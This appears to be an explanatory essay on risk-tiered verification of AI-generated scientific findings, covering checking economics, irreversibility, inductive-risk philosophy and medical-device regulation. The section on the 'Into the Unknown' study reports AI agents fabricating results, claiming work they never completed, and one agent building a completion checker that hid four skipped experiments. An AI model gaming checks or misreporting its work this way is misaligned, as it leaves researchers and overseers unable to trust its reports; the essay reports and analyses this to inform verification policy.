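# Risk-tiered verification requirements for AI-generated findings

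## Why AI-generated findings cannot all be checked equally

Risk-tiered verification requires more checking for claims that would cause more harm if they were wrong. Regulators have long treated products this way. A pacemaker must meet stricter requirements than a bandage, and the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems along similar lines. Several researchers now want to extend the idea to scientific findings, because AI systems produce proofs, predictions, analyses and whole papers faster than people can check them. No general requirements of this kind appear to be in force for findings, so much of the evidence about how they would work comes from fields such as medical devices, banking and aviation.

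A finding is a claim that someone presents as knowledge for others to act on or build on, such as a proof, a predicted protein structure or an experimental result. The claimant is the person, laboratory or company that presents the finding and wants others to accept it. Verification is any procedure meant to detect whether a finding is wrong before anyone relies on it. It can be as simple as a script that looks up the references or as demanding as a clinical trial. A tier is a class of findings with the same minimum verification requirement.

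An independent check is stricter than verification in general because the checker must not have produced the finding, must gain nothing from its acceptance, and must be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the producer. With AI, the last condition is easy to break. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites work on frontier models from four providers whose errors in chemistry and physics correlated above 0.8, so a second model may well approve what the first got wrong.

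### The gap between generating and checking

Unreliable papers existed long before AI, but the filters against them, such as peer review and journal prestige, developed when even a bad paper took months to write. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this effort was part of the filter, since few people would spend that much time and expertise on something they did not take seriously. AI has removed much of the work of writing a paper but little of the work of checking one. Every reader who wants to know whether a paper's conclusions hold must still pick out the central claims, find the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims.

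Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review. Submissions rose 26.8%, from 181,595 between January and August 2025 to 230,322 in the same months of 2026. Those to the mathematics list rose 33.5%. They then compared mathematics with a weighted combination of other arXiv subject lists that had tracked it closely up to the end of 2025, and found that mathematics in 2026 was 11.9% higher. The comparison fields also use AI, and the method does not identify how much of the growth AI caused. However, the number of author names with ten or more mathematics submissions in eight months rose from 107 to 289, which is at least suggestive of AI's influence.

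Nee and colleagues point out that if one researcher can produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts while reviewers' hours stay fixed, the checking time per manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. At arXiv's overall growth rate, that time would fall by about a fifth in a year. arXiv has already received more nonscientific submissions than its moderators could handle. In late 2025 and January 2026, it responded by widening its endorsement requirements, under which an established author vouches for a newcomer.

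Some projections are much steeper but deserve less weight. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) uses measurements by the research organisation METR, in which the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Holding human checking capacity constant, Mo projects a gap 250 to 30,000 times wider within five years. But task length does not measure the number of findings, and checking capacity will grow if AI does some of the checking.

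The volume of new papers would matter less if they were sound. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether they are. Ten scientists, nearly all with present or past posts at US Department of Energy laboratories, took their own papers, proposed follow-up studies that nobody had yet published, and set the conditions an acceptable follow-up would have to meet. This gave fifteen open problems, all solvable by computation alone. Nine AI agents attempted every problem. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the full list of conditions, internet access and no time limit, and submitted a paper with its code and logs. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each of the 135 submissions four times, and an item counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

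None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity conditions, which concern whether a paper honestly reflects the work behind it. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its own code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. A single failed item was enough to fail a submission, but a pass mark of 90% of the items would still have failed 104. Six of the agents had no submission that passed on integrity, while GPT-5.6-Sol passed on 6 of 15 and its successor GPT-6-Astra on 11. The defect rate may therefore be falling quickly with newer models, but GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so its score was not independently checked.

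Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions by hand. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four out of its launch schedule, and then built its completion checker from that schedule. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and rerunning it would not have revealed the four missing experiments.

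These agents worked without supervision. Most published papers have a human author who could catch mistakes, but some errors still get through. Castellacci and colleagues report an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. The auditors found one such reference for every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one for every 277 by early 2026, about a tenfold increase.

Checking can take much less time than producing the work. In a study by Lee and colleagues, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce the papers and the judge took 63 hours to grade them, under half an hour per paper. This speed depended on scientists having spelled out beforehand what an acceptable paper must contain, and on the agents having handed over their code and logs. An ordinary journal submission comes with no such list of requirements. The work is heavy when people have to compare papers with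 the underlying records. The review standard for *FARS* (2026), an automated research system that generated 166 papers in one deployment, calls for reviewers to check each manuscript against its code, experiment logs and raw output for eight kinds of integrity failure.

Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap by writing fewer false papers and catching more of them, because anyone can keep using a worse model and paper mills profit from papers that merely look right. Ma also argues that generation scales more easily than checking, since one improvement lets a single actor produce many more papers, while each paper must still be checked individually. The point about worse models is hard to answer, but the one about scaling looks weaker now that an AI judge can grade papers about thirty times as fast as agents write them. Automated checks can keep up with volume where their preconditions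 hold, which they do far more in some fields than in others.

### How the cost of a check differs by field

Strict checking is easiest in mathematics. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should and decide whether the theorem matters. Computational science comes fairly close, since anyone can rerun a program if the code and its software environment are still available. But Nee and colleagues describe how less of the checking can be automated as the questions become more physical. Software is good at checking equations, units and syntax, and often helps in testing whether a numerical method converges. Expert judgment matters much more in deciding whether a result respects conservation laws and agrees with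 observation, and in choosing between competing explanations.

Checking an AI-generated finding in biology usually requires laboratory experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced some 200 million predicted structures, and Mo asks which of them anyone will validate when experiments can cover only a small fraction. The model's confidence scores can't fully guide that choice, because even high-confidence predictions contain errors. Mo cites an analysis of 74 structures from one family of cell receptors. The later AlphaFold3 captured their overall architecture but often misplaced the ligands, the molecules that bind to the receptors, and drug design depends on getting those positions right.

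Testing whether a drug works requires patients who take it, a comparison group who do not, and time for the disease to run its course. A five-year survival rate takes five years to observe, however fast the computers are. Cory-Wright observes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily keep pace with AI-generated ideas, and that no universal framework can verify every scientific claim. A strict check can therefore take seconds of computing for a formal proof and years of work for a medicine. Because the harm a finding could do is separate from the effort needed to check it, a rule based only on harm would leave some strict checks unused even though they take very little effort.

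### Three policies and what each gives up

A hypothetical institute receives 1,000 AI-generated findings in a month and has 1,000 hours of expert time to check them. A thorough check takes 20 hours per finding.

If the institute checks everything strictly, it clears 50 findings and 950 wait. It loses speed and whatever good the correct findings among the 950 would have done. The backlog also grows every month. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) calls such a backlog of unresolved claims "verification debt". Some people will act on unchecked findings rather than wait. Strict entry rules can also exclude people who should be admitted. Nee and colleagues warn that endorsement requirements raise barriers for independent scholars and for researchers at poorly connected institutions.

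If a venue checks every finding lightly, each gets an hour and nobody waits, but the venue misses errors that take longer than an hour to find, including errors in the few findings that could injure someone. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which a venue rigorously audits a random subset of accepted papers, for instance by reproducing the code. Researchers who submit fragile results then run a risk even if an audit is unlikely, which may well deter carelessness. But because random selection ignores stakes, a venue that audits 2% of its papers will, on average, leave 98% of the dangerous ones unaudited.

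Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 findings could lead to serious or irreversible harm, meaning harm that would be impossible or impractical to undo once the error is discovered. Under tiering, the institute would spend 800 hours on those 40 and about twelve minutes on each of the other 960. It would give up assurance about the lower tier, where errors will pass and other researchers may build on them. Someone would also have to sort the findings, and could sort them wrongly. If 100 findings belonged in the top tier, they would need 2,000 hours, and the institute would again have a backlog. The case for tiering therefore depends on dangerous findings being few and on someone being able to recognise them in advance.

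### Which tiered rules are in force

As of December 2026, binding law applies to AI-generated findings mainly through rules on products. A company that wants to sell a drug must satisfy the approval rules however its evidence was produced, and device law and the AI Act impose heavier duties on riskier systems. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not certify science. In scientific publishing, arXiv has a rule that faintly resembles tiering. According to Ma, its computer science section has accepted survey articles only after successful peer review since October 2025. arXiv introduced the rule in response to a flood of easily written surveys, and it sorts submissions by article type without considering potential harm.

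The closest thing to a finished tiered rule for findings is M15, an international guideline on computer models that support decisions in drug development. Its assessment elements, as quoted by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, include the model's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted M15 in January 2026 (*ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development*, 2026), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in June (*M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, 2026). M15 covers models in general rather than AI in particular, and as guidance it has less force than law.

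The FDA's draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), addresses AI output that companies submit as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It bases the scrutiny of a model on reliance, which is how far the decision rests on the AI output rather than on other evidence, and on decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong. Both depend on the context of use, the specific question that the output helps to answer. The need for the framework is practical, since FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026) still listed the framework as a draft with nonbinding recommendations. It may stay a draft for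 a while, since Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left the direction of its AI work unclear.

European rules on AI in medicines manufacturing are also unfinished. A draft annex to the EU's manufacturing guide would have kept generative AI out of critical applications, but by June 2026 the EMA was reassessing that limit, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. In January 2026, the EMA and FDA jointly issued ten principles that favour a risk-based approach, but Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, describes them as points that companies should consider.

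The broader schemes are all academic proposals, and they sort by different criteria. Mo would sort mainly by stakes, with automated checks for low-stakes claims, human inspection of samples for medium-stakes ones and full human review for high-stakes ones. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter oversight. Nee and colleagues sort by research task: help with grammar needs only a human reader, while constructing a proof or interpreting a physical result calls for an independent method or expert. Castellacci and colleagues score tasks by multiplying the chance that an AI-induced error goes undetected by the consequence of its spreading through the literature. Language editing scores low on both and statistical analysis scores high. Their scheme, however, determines how much authors must disclose about their use of AI, which is less demanding than having someone check the work.

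### Competition and gaming

Whether any such scheme should be adopted depends on two questions. The first is whether tiering helps laboratories maintain strict standards under competition. A laboratory that spends 20 hours checking every finding will publish after a rival that spends one. Castellacci and colleagues describe an escalation in which the output expected of everyone rises once AI assistance becomes standard, so the pressure to skip checks grows as AI use spreads. Tiering might make strict standards easier to maintain, since a laboratory would face the long delay for only a few findings. But those few may also be the findings where publishing first matters most.

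Tiering may also invite gaming, because a claimant can avoid months of checking by describing a finding as low-risk. Experience with a much milder rule is discouraging. Major publishers have required authors to disclose AI use since 2023, but according to figures that Castellacci and colleagues cite, only 1.5% of medical manuscripts do so, and disclosing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Some of the authors who disclosed nothing presumably used no AI. Still, if a penalty that small discourages disclosure, the prospect of months of checking gives authors a far stronger reason to understate a finding's risk.

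## How the cost of an error sets the amount of checking

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the finding is wrong, the loss *L* if it is wrong and someone uses it, the chance *d* that the check catches the error, and the cost *c* of the check, including the harm from any delay. People who use the finding unchecked lose *p* × *L* on average. People who check first pay *c*, and they still suffer the loss when the finding is wrong and the check misses the error, so their average cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore cheaper when

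*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The formula does not account for false alarms, so if a check sometimes rejects correct findings, *c* should also include the value of those findings.

### A worked example

Suppose an institute has 1,000 AI-generated findings, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. A check costs $20,000 and catches 80% of errors. For 950 routine findings, an error would cost $50,000, so a check prevents only $2,000 in losses on average and isn't worth making. For the other 50, an error would cost $10 million, so a check prevents $400,000 in losses on average, twenty times its cost. A check is worth making when an error would cost more than $500,000.

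| Policy | Cost of checks | Average losses from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $27.4 million | $27.4 million |
| Check all 1,000 | $20 million | $5.5 million | $25.5 million |
| Check only the 50 | $1 million | $7.4 million | $8.4 million |

Compared with checking everything, tiering saves $19 million in checks but lets through errors in routine findings that cost $1.9 million, for a net saving of $17.1 million. Checking everything is only slightly better than checking nothing, because most of the money goes on checks that cost ten times the losses they prevent.

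Tiering would lose this advantage if a check cost less than $2,000, because the institute should then check all 1,000 findings. A field with formal proofs may already be in that position. Tiering would also lose its advantage if more than half of the findings were wrong (*p* > 50%), because the $20,000 check would then be worth making even on routine findings. An error rate that high is a real possibility for unsupervised AI work, since most of the agent-written papers that Lee and colleagues tested failed on integrity. An integrity failure does not always make the central result wrong, but an institute that assumed a 5% error rate for such papers would probably check far too few of them.

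The same reasoning applies when the institute can choose between checks. Suppose a $500 automated check catches 30% of errors. With *p* at 5%, it is worth running on any finding where an error would cost more than about $33,000. Moving up to the $20,000 check costs another $19,500 and catches another 50% of errors, so the stricter check is worth the extra money only when the loss exceeds $780,000. This gives three tiers, with no check at the bottom, an automated one in the middle and a strict one at the top. The boundaries should move whenever a check becomes cheaper or catches more errors.

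### How many sorting mistakes tiering can absorb

The $17.1 million advantage over checking everything assumes that the institute recognises all 50 dangerous findings. It may under-classify some of them, placing them in a lower tier than their risk warrants. Each such mistake saves $20,000 on checking but adds $400,000 in average losses, for a net cost of $380,000, so 45 mistakes would erase the advantage. If an error in a dangerous finding would cost $100 million instead, each mistake has a net cost of $3.98 million, and five are enough to erase the advantage.

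The percentage of dangerous findings that an institute sorts correctly is therefore a poor measure of how well its tiers work. If it misses 10% of them, tiering is still much better than checking everything when the loss is $10 million, but worse when the loss is $100 million.

Putting a finding in too high a tier costs much less than putting it in too low a tier. Each routine finding placed in the top tier wastes $18,000, so 21 such mistakes cost about as much as missing one $10 million finding. An institute that is unsure about a finding should usually choose the higher tier, at least while its experts have time to spare. Claimants have an incentive to choose the lower tier, unless audits and penalties offset what they gain from it.

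### Irreversible errors and the value of waiting

A larger *L* justifies more checking, but *L* does not account for whether an error can be undone. Two economics papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), study choices where a planner can develop wild land now or wait and learn more. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, will choose the irreversible option too often.

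In an invented example, an AI-generated finding indicates that an engineered bacterium would clear a pollutant from a lake, but nobody could remove the bacterium after its release. The finding has a 90% chance of being right. Releasing the bacterium brings a benefit of $2 million in the first year. In the second year, it brings a benefit of $20 million if the finding is right and a loss of $100 million if it is wrong. By the end of the first year, a trial in a closed tank will show whether the finding is right.

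Releasing the bacterium now is worth $10 million on average ($2 million + 0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × $100 million). Waiting for the trial is worth $18 million on average (0.9 × $20 million), because the institute gives up the first $2 million but then releases the bacterium only if the trial goes well.

Now suppose the institute could remove the bacterium after a year at no cost. It could release the bacterium at once, collect the $2 million, and remove it if the trial went badly. This option is worth $20 million, so releasing it now is better than waiting. The possible loss from leaving a harmful bacterium in the lake is still $100 million, and the chance of error is the same. The best choice differs because evidence that arrives after the release can prevent the loss only if the bacterium can be removed.

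Economists call the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. If *X* is the second-year benefit of release, which may be negative, it equals

E[max(0, *X*)] − max(0, E[*X*])

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is what the institute can expect if it learns *X* before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it must choose without learning. In the example these are $18 million and $8 million, so the quasi-option value is $10 million. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, show that it can never be negative, since someone who learns the outcome first can always do at least as well as someone who must guess. The result also holds for a planner who has no particular dislike of risk.

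If waiting counts as a check that catches every error, the checking rule gives the same figure, since 0.1 × 1 × $100 million is $10 million. But the rule does not show whether the check has to come before the finding is used. A tiered regime therefore needs a separate test of whether people can reverse a use, and if they can't, it should require them to wait for a specified piece of evidence. The wait has to have an end, because holding back for a year with no trial planned would cost the institute $2 million and produce no new evidence.

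Even a small quasi-option value, the value of waiting for information, can change a decision. Mäler and Fisher describe an analysis of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand, which divided the land into four plots and compared preservation with farming and plantations over three 12-year periods. The quasi-option value was only 1.6% of the total, but when the analysts left it out, the best plan developed one more plot and left half as much parkland.

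*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. For scientific findings, a more practical problem is that delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a finding about a medicine is correct, some patients may die while researchers confirm it, and the simple model does not account for that harm.

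### Whether evidence standards should rise with the stakes

Philosophers have debated a similar rule since the mid-twentieth century. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and Rudner argues that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The choice of significance level in statistics also depends on the seriousness of a mistake. A researcher who uses the common 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of reporting an effect where none exists, and mathematics alone can't determine whether 5% is the right level.

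One objection is that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replies that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) defends the objection with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample support the hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify injecting pet monkeys but too weak to justify injecting children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which use is intended. A single decision to accept or reject it will therefore be wrong for one of the two uses. Applying the strictest standard to both doesn't solve the problem, because that standard is wrong for the monkeys. A scientific law may bear on any number of decisions, so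 Jeffrey thinks it makes no sense to speak of *the* harm of accepting one by mistake.

Jeffrey concludes that scientists should either supply a probability and let each user weigh the stakes, or make a separate decision for each use. This view has problems, several of which Jeffrey admits. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it does not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations without saying how likely they are to be true. Rudner argues that assigning a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey denies this but still counts the objection among the weightiest difficulties.

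A later reply seems to deserve more weight in practice. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that scientists risk being wrong long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and pick background assumptions. People who see only the final result cannot weigh these earlier risks.

Douglas's main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue three times and reported different numbers of tumours. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Treating borderline growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer and could lead to weak regulation, while treating them as cancerous could impose needless costs on industry. The 1990 reading, which the paper industry had requested,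 led Maine to relax its rules.

The next step, interpretation, had even larger consequences. Some countries assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others, including the United States, assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The data fitted both assumptions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as the others did.

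A regulator given a probability calculated from the slides would have seen none of these choices. The problem may well be worse for AI-generated findings, because an agent can make such choices without leaving a clear account of them, as did the agent that dropped four planned experiments and then reported a complete set. Jeffrey is right that the evidence a finding needs depends on its use, but whoever produces a probability still has to think about the stakes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who advise governments.

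### Findings with many unknown users

Both approaches have problems when a finding has many users whom nobody can list in advance. A teacher might show a predicted protein structure from a public database in a lecture, a chemist might use it to choose compounds for testing, and a company might rely on it to skip a laboratory experiment before giving a drug to patients. Rudner's approach requires whoever releases the structure to pick one standard of evidence. A standard strict enough for the company's use would make the teacher and the chemist wait for an experiment that their own uses don't justify, while one that suits the chemist would expose the patients to a risk that nobody has properly examined.

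Jeffrey's approach avoids that choice, and the FDA's draft framework is similar in that it ties scrutiny to the context of use. But when users decide for themselves, they may check too little. Suppose that 500 laboratories use the structure, that an error would cost each of them $50,000, and that the other figures are the same as in the worked example. A check would save each laboratory $2,000 on average, so none of them has reason to pay $20,000 for it, even though sharing one check would save them $1 million in total. A shared check is worth its cost once there are more than ten such users. The *L* of a published finding should therefore be the sum of the losses to everyone who uses it, and somebody has to pay for the check on behalf of them all.

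The expected loss should also include dangerous uses that may never happen. A 1% chance that someone will rely on the structure where an error would cost $100 million adds $1 million to the expected loss. That is twice the $500,000 at which the strict check becomes worthwhile, so the check is worthwhile even if every known use is harmless.

It probably makes sense to divide the checking between those who release a finding and those who use it. The claimant or publisher would run the checks justified by all foreseeable uses combined, and would report an estimated error rate and the main choices behind the result. Anyone who wanted to use the finding for something more dangerous would have to check it again for that purpose. This second check depends on users recognising that their purpose is more dangerous than those the publisher considered.

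### Ranking findings by replication value

A laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress without putting a dollar figure on every error, as long as it knows which findings to check first. Psychologists faced this problem before AI, because they had far more published studies than money to repeat them. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding what to replicate*, define the replication value of a claim as

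replication value = value × uncertainty

Value here means the importance of knowing whether the claim is true. Uncertainty runs from 0, when people are sure the claim is true or sure it is false, to 1, when both are equally likely. Value multiplied by uncertainty gives the benefit of a study that would remove all doubt, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. Real studies cost money and leave some doubt, so Isager and colleagues also account for a study's cost and its power to reduce uncertainty, which brings their approach close to the checking rule.

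The checking rule and replication value still disagree about findings that are probably false. The checking rule favors a check more strongly as *p* rises, because it assumes that people will use the finding unless a check stops them. Replication value is highest when a claim is as likely to be true as false, and falls as people become sure that it is false. The checking rule seems the better guide for AI-generated findings that people use by default, though another study of a claim that nobody believes would be a waste.

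Researchers already choose which studies to replicate in roughly this way. Isager and colleagues reviewed 68 replication reports that explained the choice of study. Value came up in 52, uncertainty in 51, and low cost or feasibility in only four.

Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, turn the idea into a formula that needs only published information:

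score = citations ÷ (age in years + 1) × 1 ÷ √(sample size)

A two-year-old paper with 30 citations and 100 participants scores 1. In a test on psychology papers, 167 studies that other researchers had chosen to replicate had a median score of 1.01, compared with 0.22 for 4,071 comparison studies. The formula's scores therefore match researchers' own choices to some extent, but this is fairly weak evidence that it identifies the studies most worth repeating. The citation counts also date from 2020, after the replications had begun, so the replications may have attracted some of the citations.

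The formula is of little use for new AI-generated findings. A paper with no citations scores zero however dangerous an error in it would be, and sample size has no clear meaning for a proof or a predicted structure. Citations are also a poor guide to a paper's effect on medicine or public policy. Isager and colleagues recommend the score only as a first filter before experts look more closely. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* relies on experts from the start to draw up a list of considerations.

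A ranked list also cannot establish how much risk should put a finding in the top tier, because it gives the order in which to check findings but no point at which to stop.

### When the error rate and the loss are guesses

Setting that boundary requires estimates of *p* and *L*, which are hardest to obtain for new kinds of AI-generated findings. An error rate comes from a track record, which a new model lacks. Rates measured on an older model can mislead because its successor may do much better, as one did in tests by Lee and colleagues. The loss depends on uses that may not exist yet. Douglas acknowledges a grey area in which a result will probably be useful but nobody can foresee what an error would do, and leaves such cases to individual debate.

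Rough estimates are enough to sort findings with very large or very small potential losses. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the loss at which the $20,000 check becomes worthwhile ranges from $2.5 million at 1% to $50,000 at 50%. A finding that could cost $10 million belongs in the top tier across that whole range, and one that could cost $10,000 belongs below it. Only findings between these thresholds need a better estimate of *p*. The coarse consequence scores that some regulators use instead of dollar figures may therefore work nearly as well at the extremes.

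A more cautious response is to assume the worst. Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which is to choose the option with the smallest maximum risk. In the worked example, this means treating every finding as wrong, so the strict check is worth making whenever an error would cost more than $25,000. All 1,000 findings would then need the strict check, and there would be no tiers. Jeffrey considers minimax far too cautious as a general policy but grants that it suits some decisions, though he cannot say which. It might plausibly suit irreversible uses of findings from a system with no track record. An institute could assume the worst for those uses and keep using its best estimates for everything else.

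## Sorting by category of use: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Estimating an error rate and a potential loss for every finding takes time and a lot of guesswork. Product regulators mostly avoid this by deciding in advance how risky each category of product is. Whoever sells a new product looks up its category and follows the rules for it. The United States has sorted medical devices this way since 1976, and the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems in a similar way. Both systems require someone to state what the product is for.

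### How the United States sorts medical devices

The FDA recognises about 1,700 generic types of device and assigns each to one of three classes. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the class depends on the device's intended use and the risk to the patient or user. For example, a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, but if the manufacturer adds on the label that it is for cutting the cornea, that narrower use also counts in the classification.

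Devices in all three classes must meet general controls, such as registering the factory, listing the device with the FDA and following good manufacturing practice. Under the law, these are sufficient for Class I, the lowest-risk class. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as a performance standard, special labelling or a study after the device goes on sale. Class III devices need premarket approval as well as the general controls. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023) describes how these classes lead to different routes to market.

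The easiest route is exemption, in which the manufacturer registers, lists the device and starts selling it. About 74% of Class I device types qualify. Most Class II devices take a route called 510(k). At least 90 days before selling the device, the manufacturer sends the FDA a comparison with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must provide data showing that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer chooses the predicate, but the FDA can reject the comparison.

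A new kind of device with no predicate goes into Class III automatically, even if it is harmless. The De Novo route lets its manufacturer ask for Class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, the device can go on sale and later serve as a predicate for others. The company 23andMe used this route for a test that reports customers' genetic risk of blood clots. The remaining route, premarket approval, usually requires clinical studies showing that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

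FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* counts the submissions on each route in the year to September 2025:

| Route | Example | What the manufacturer must show before sale | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Plastic bandage | Nothing beyond registration and listing | None required |
| 510(k) | Infusion pump | Equivalence to an earlier device | 4,151 (96%) |
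| De Novo | First genetic risk test | That general or special controls are enough | 69 (2%) |
| Premarket approval | Heart valve | That the device itself is safe and effective | 90 (2%) |

The 90 include major changes to devices that already had approval. The pattern is much the same for authorisations. The consultancy Emergo by UL counted 3,238 510(k) clearances, 27 De Novo authorisations and 41 premarket approvals in 2025.

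These counts omit exempt devices, which are the largest group. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* reports that 63% of all devices on the FDA's list in 2016 were exempt, 35% had come through 510(k) and 1% had premarket approval. The figures are ten years old, but they suggest how a mature tiered system can distribute its effort, with no review before sale for most devices and the strictest review for about one in a hundred. Premarket approval also takes longer, with an average total time to decision of 302 days, compared with 127 days for 510(k), according to the FDA report's figures for submissions in the year to September 2023.

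Premarket approval establishes whether a device is reasonably safe and effective, while a 510(k) review establishes only whether it is equivalent to another device, called the predicate. The Congressional Research Service points out that nobody may ever have assessed the predicate's safety. An undetected fault can therefore pass from a predicate to its successors.

Three classes are also a coarse way to describe risk. About 99% of the devices the FDA reviews are in Class II, according to *Two decades of growth and trends*, and they range from surgical gloves to knee replacements. Most AI-enabled devices are also in Class II. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI-enabled devices and found that 668 had come through 510(k), while only six reported a randomised trial. Class II status is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence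 there is for a device.

The FDA sometimes reviews a device less strictly than its class implies. When the system began, the FDA let more than 170 types of Class III device use the lighter 510(k) route until it could either move them to a lower class or demand premarket approval. In 2009, more than thirty years later, it still had not made a final decision on 26 regulations for such devices, including metal-on-metal hip implants. Tiers for scientific findings would probably start with a similar backlog, because people already rely on many findings that nobody has sorted.

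The FDA can reclassify a device type when new information appears. It must first publish a proposed order with a summary of the evidence, hold an expert panel meeting and consider public comments. These steps make it hard to lower a requirement without public notice, but they also delay any increase.

### Outside certifiers in Europe

The EU has four device classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, also based on intended purpose and inherent risk. The manufacturer classifies the device using rules in the device regulation. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the device meets the requirements. For the higher classes, it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, before putting the CE mark on the device and selling it. Class I devices that are sterile, take measurements or are reusable surgical instruments also need a notified body for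 those features, under the rules reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*.

If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, a national authority decides, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*. But a manufacturer that places its device in ordinary Class I has no notified body, so there is no outside check on classification where a manufacturer would gain most from choosing too low a class.

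Europe's experience also shows what can happen when a top tier requires more checking than reviewers can easily provide. The current regulation tightened evidence requirements in 2021, and some worried early on that there would be too few notified bodies. There were 51 by October 2025, according to MedTech Dive. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that after the rules took effect, hospitals and patients faced shortages, manufacturers withdrew some critical devices, and the EU extended the transition period several times. In December 2025 the Commission proposed tying notified bodies' involvement more closely to a device's risk. The European Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027.

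Checking continues after a device goes on sale, and is more frequent for higher classes. All manufacturers must collect data on how their devices perform. They must update their report on this data when necessary for Class I devices, at least every two years for Class IIa, and at least once a year for Classes IIb and III. A light check before sale is easier to defend when the manufacturer must keep looking for problems afterwards.

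### The four groups in the AI Act

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to *p* × *L* in the checking rule. But a company that sells an AI system does not have to calculate either, because lawmakers sorted whole categories of use into four groups in advance.

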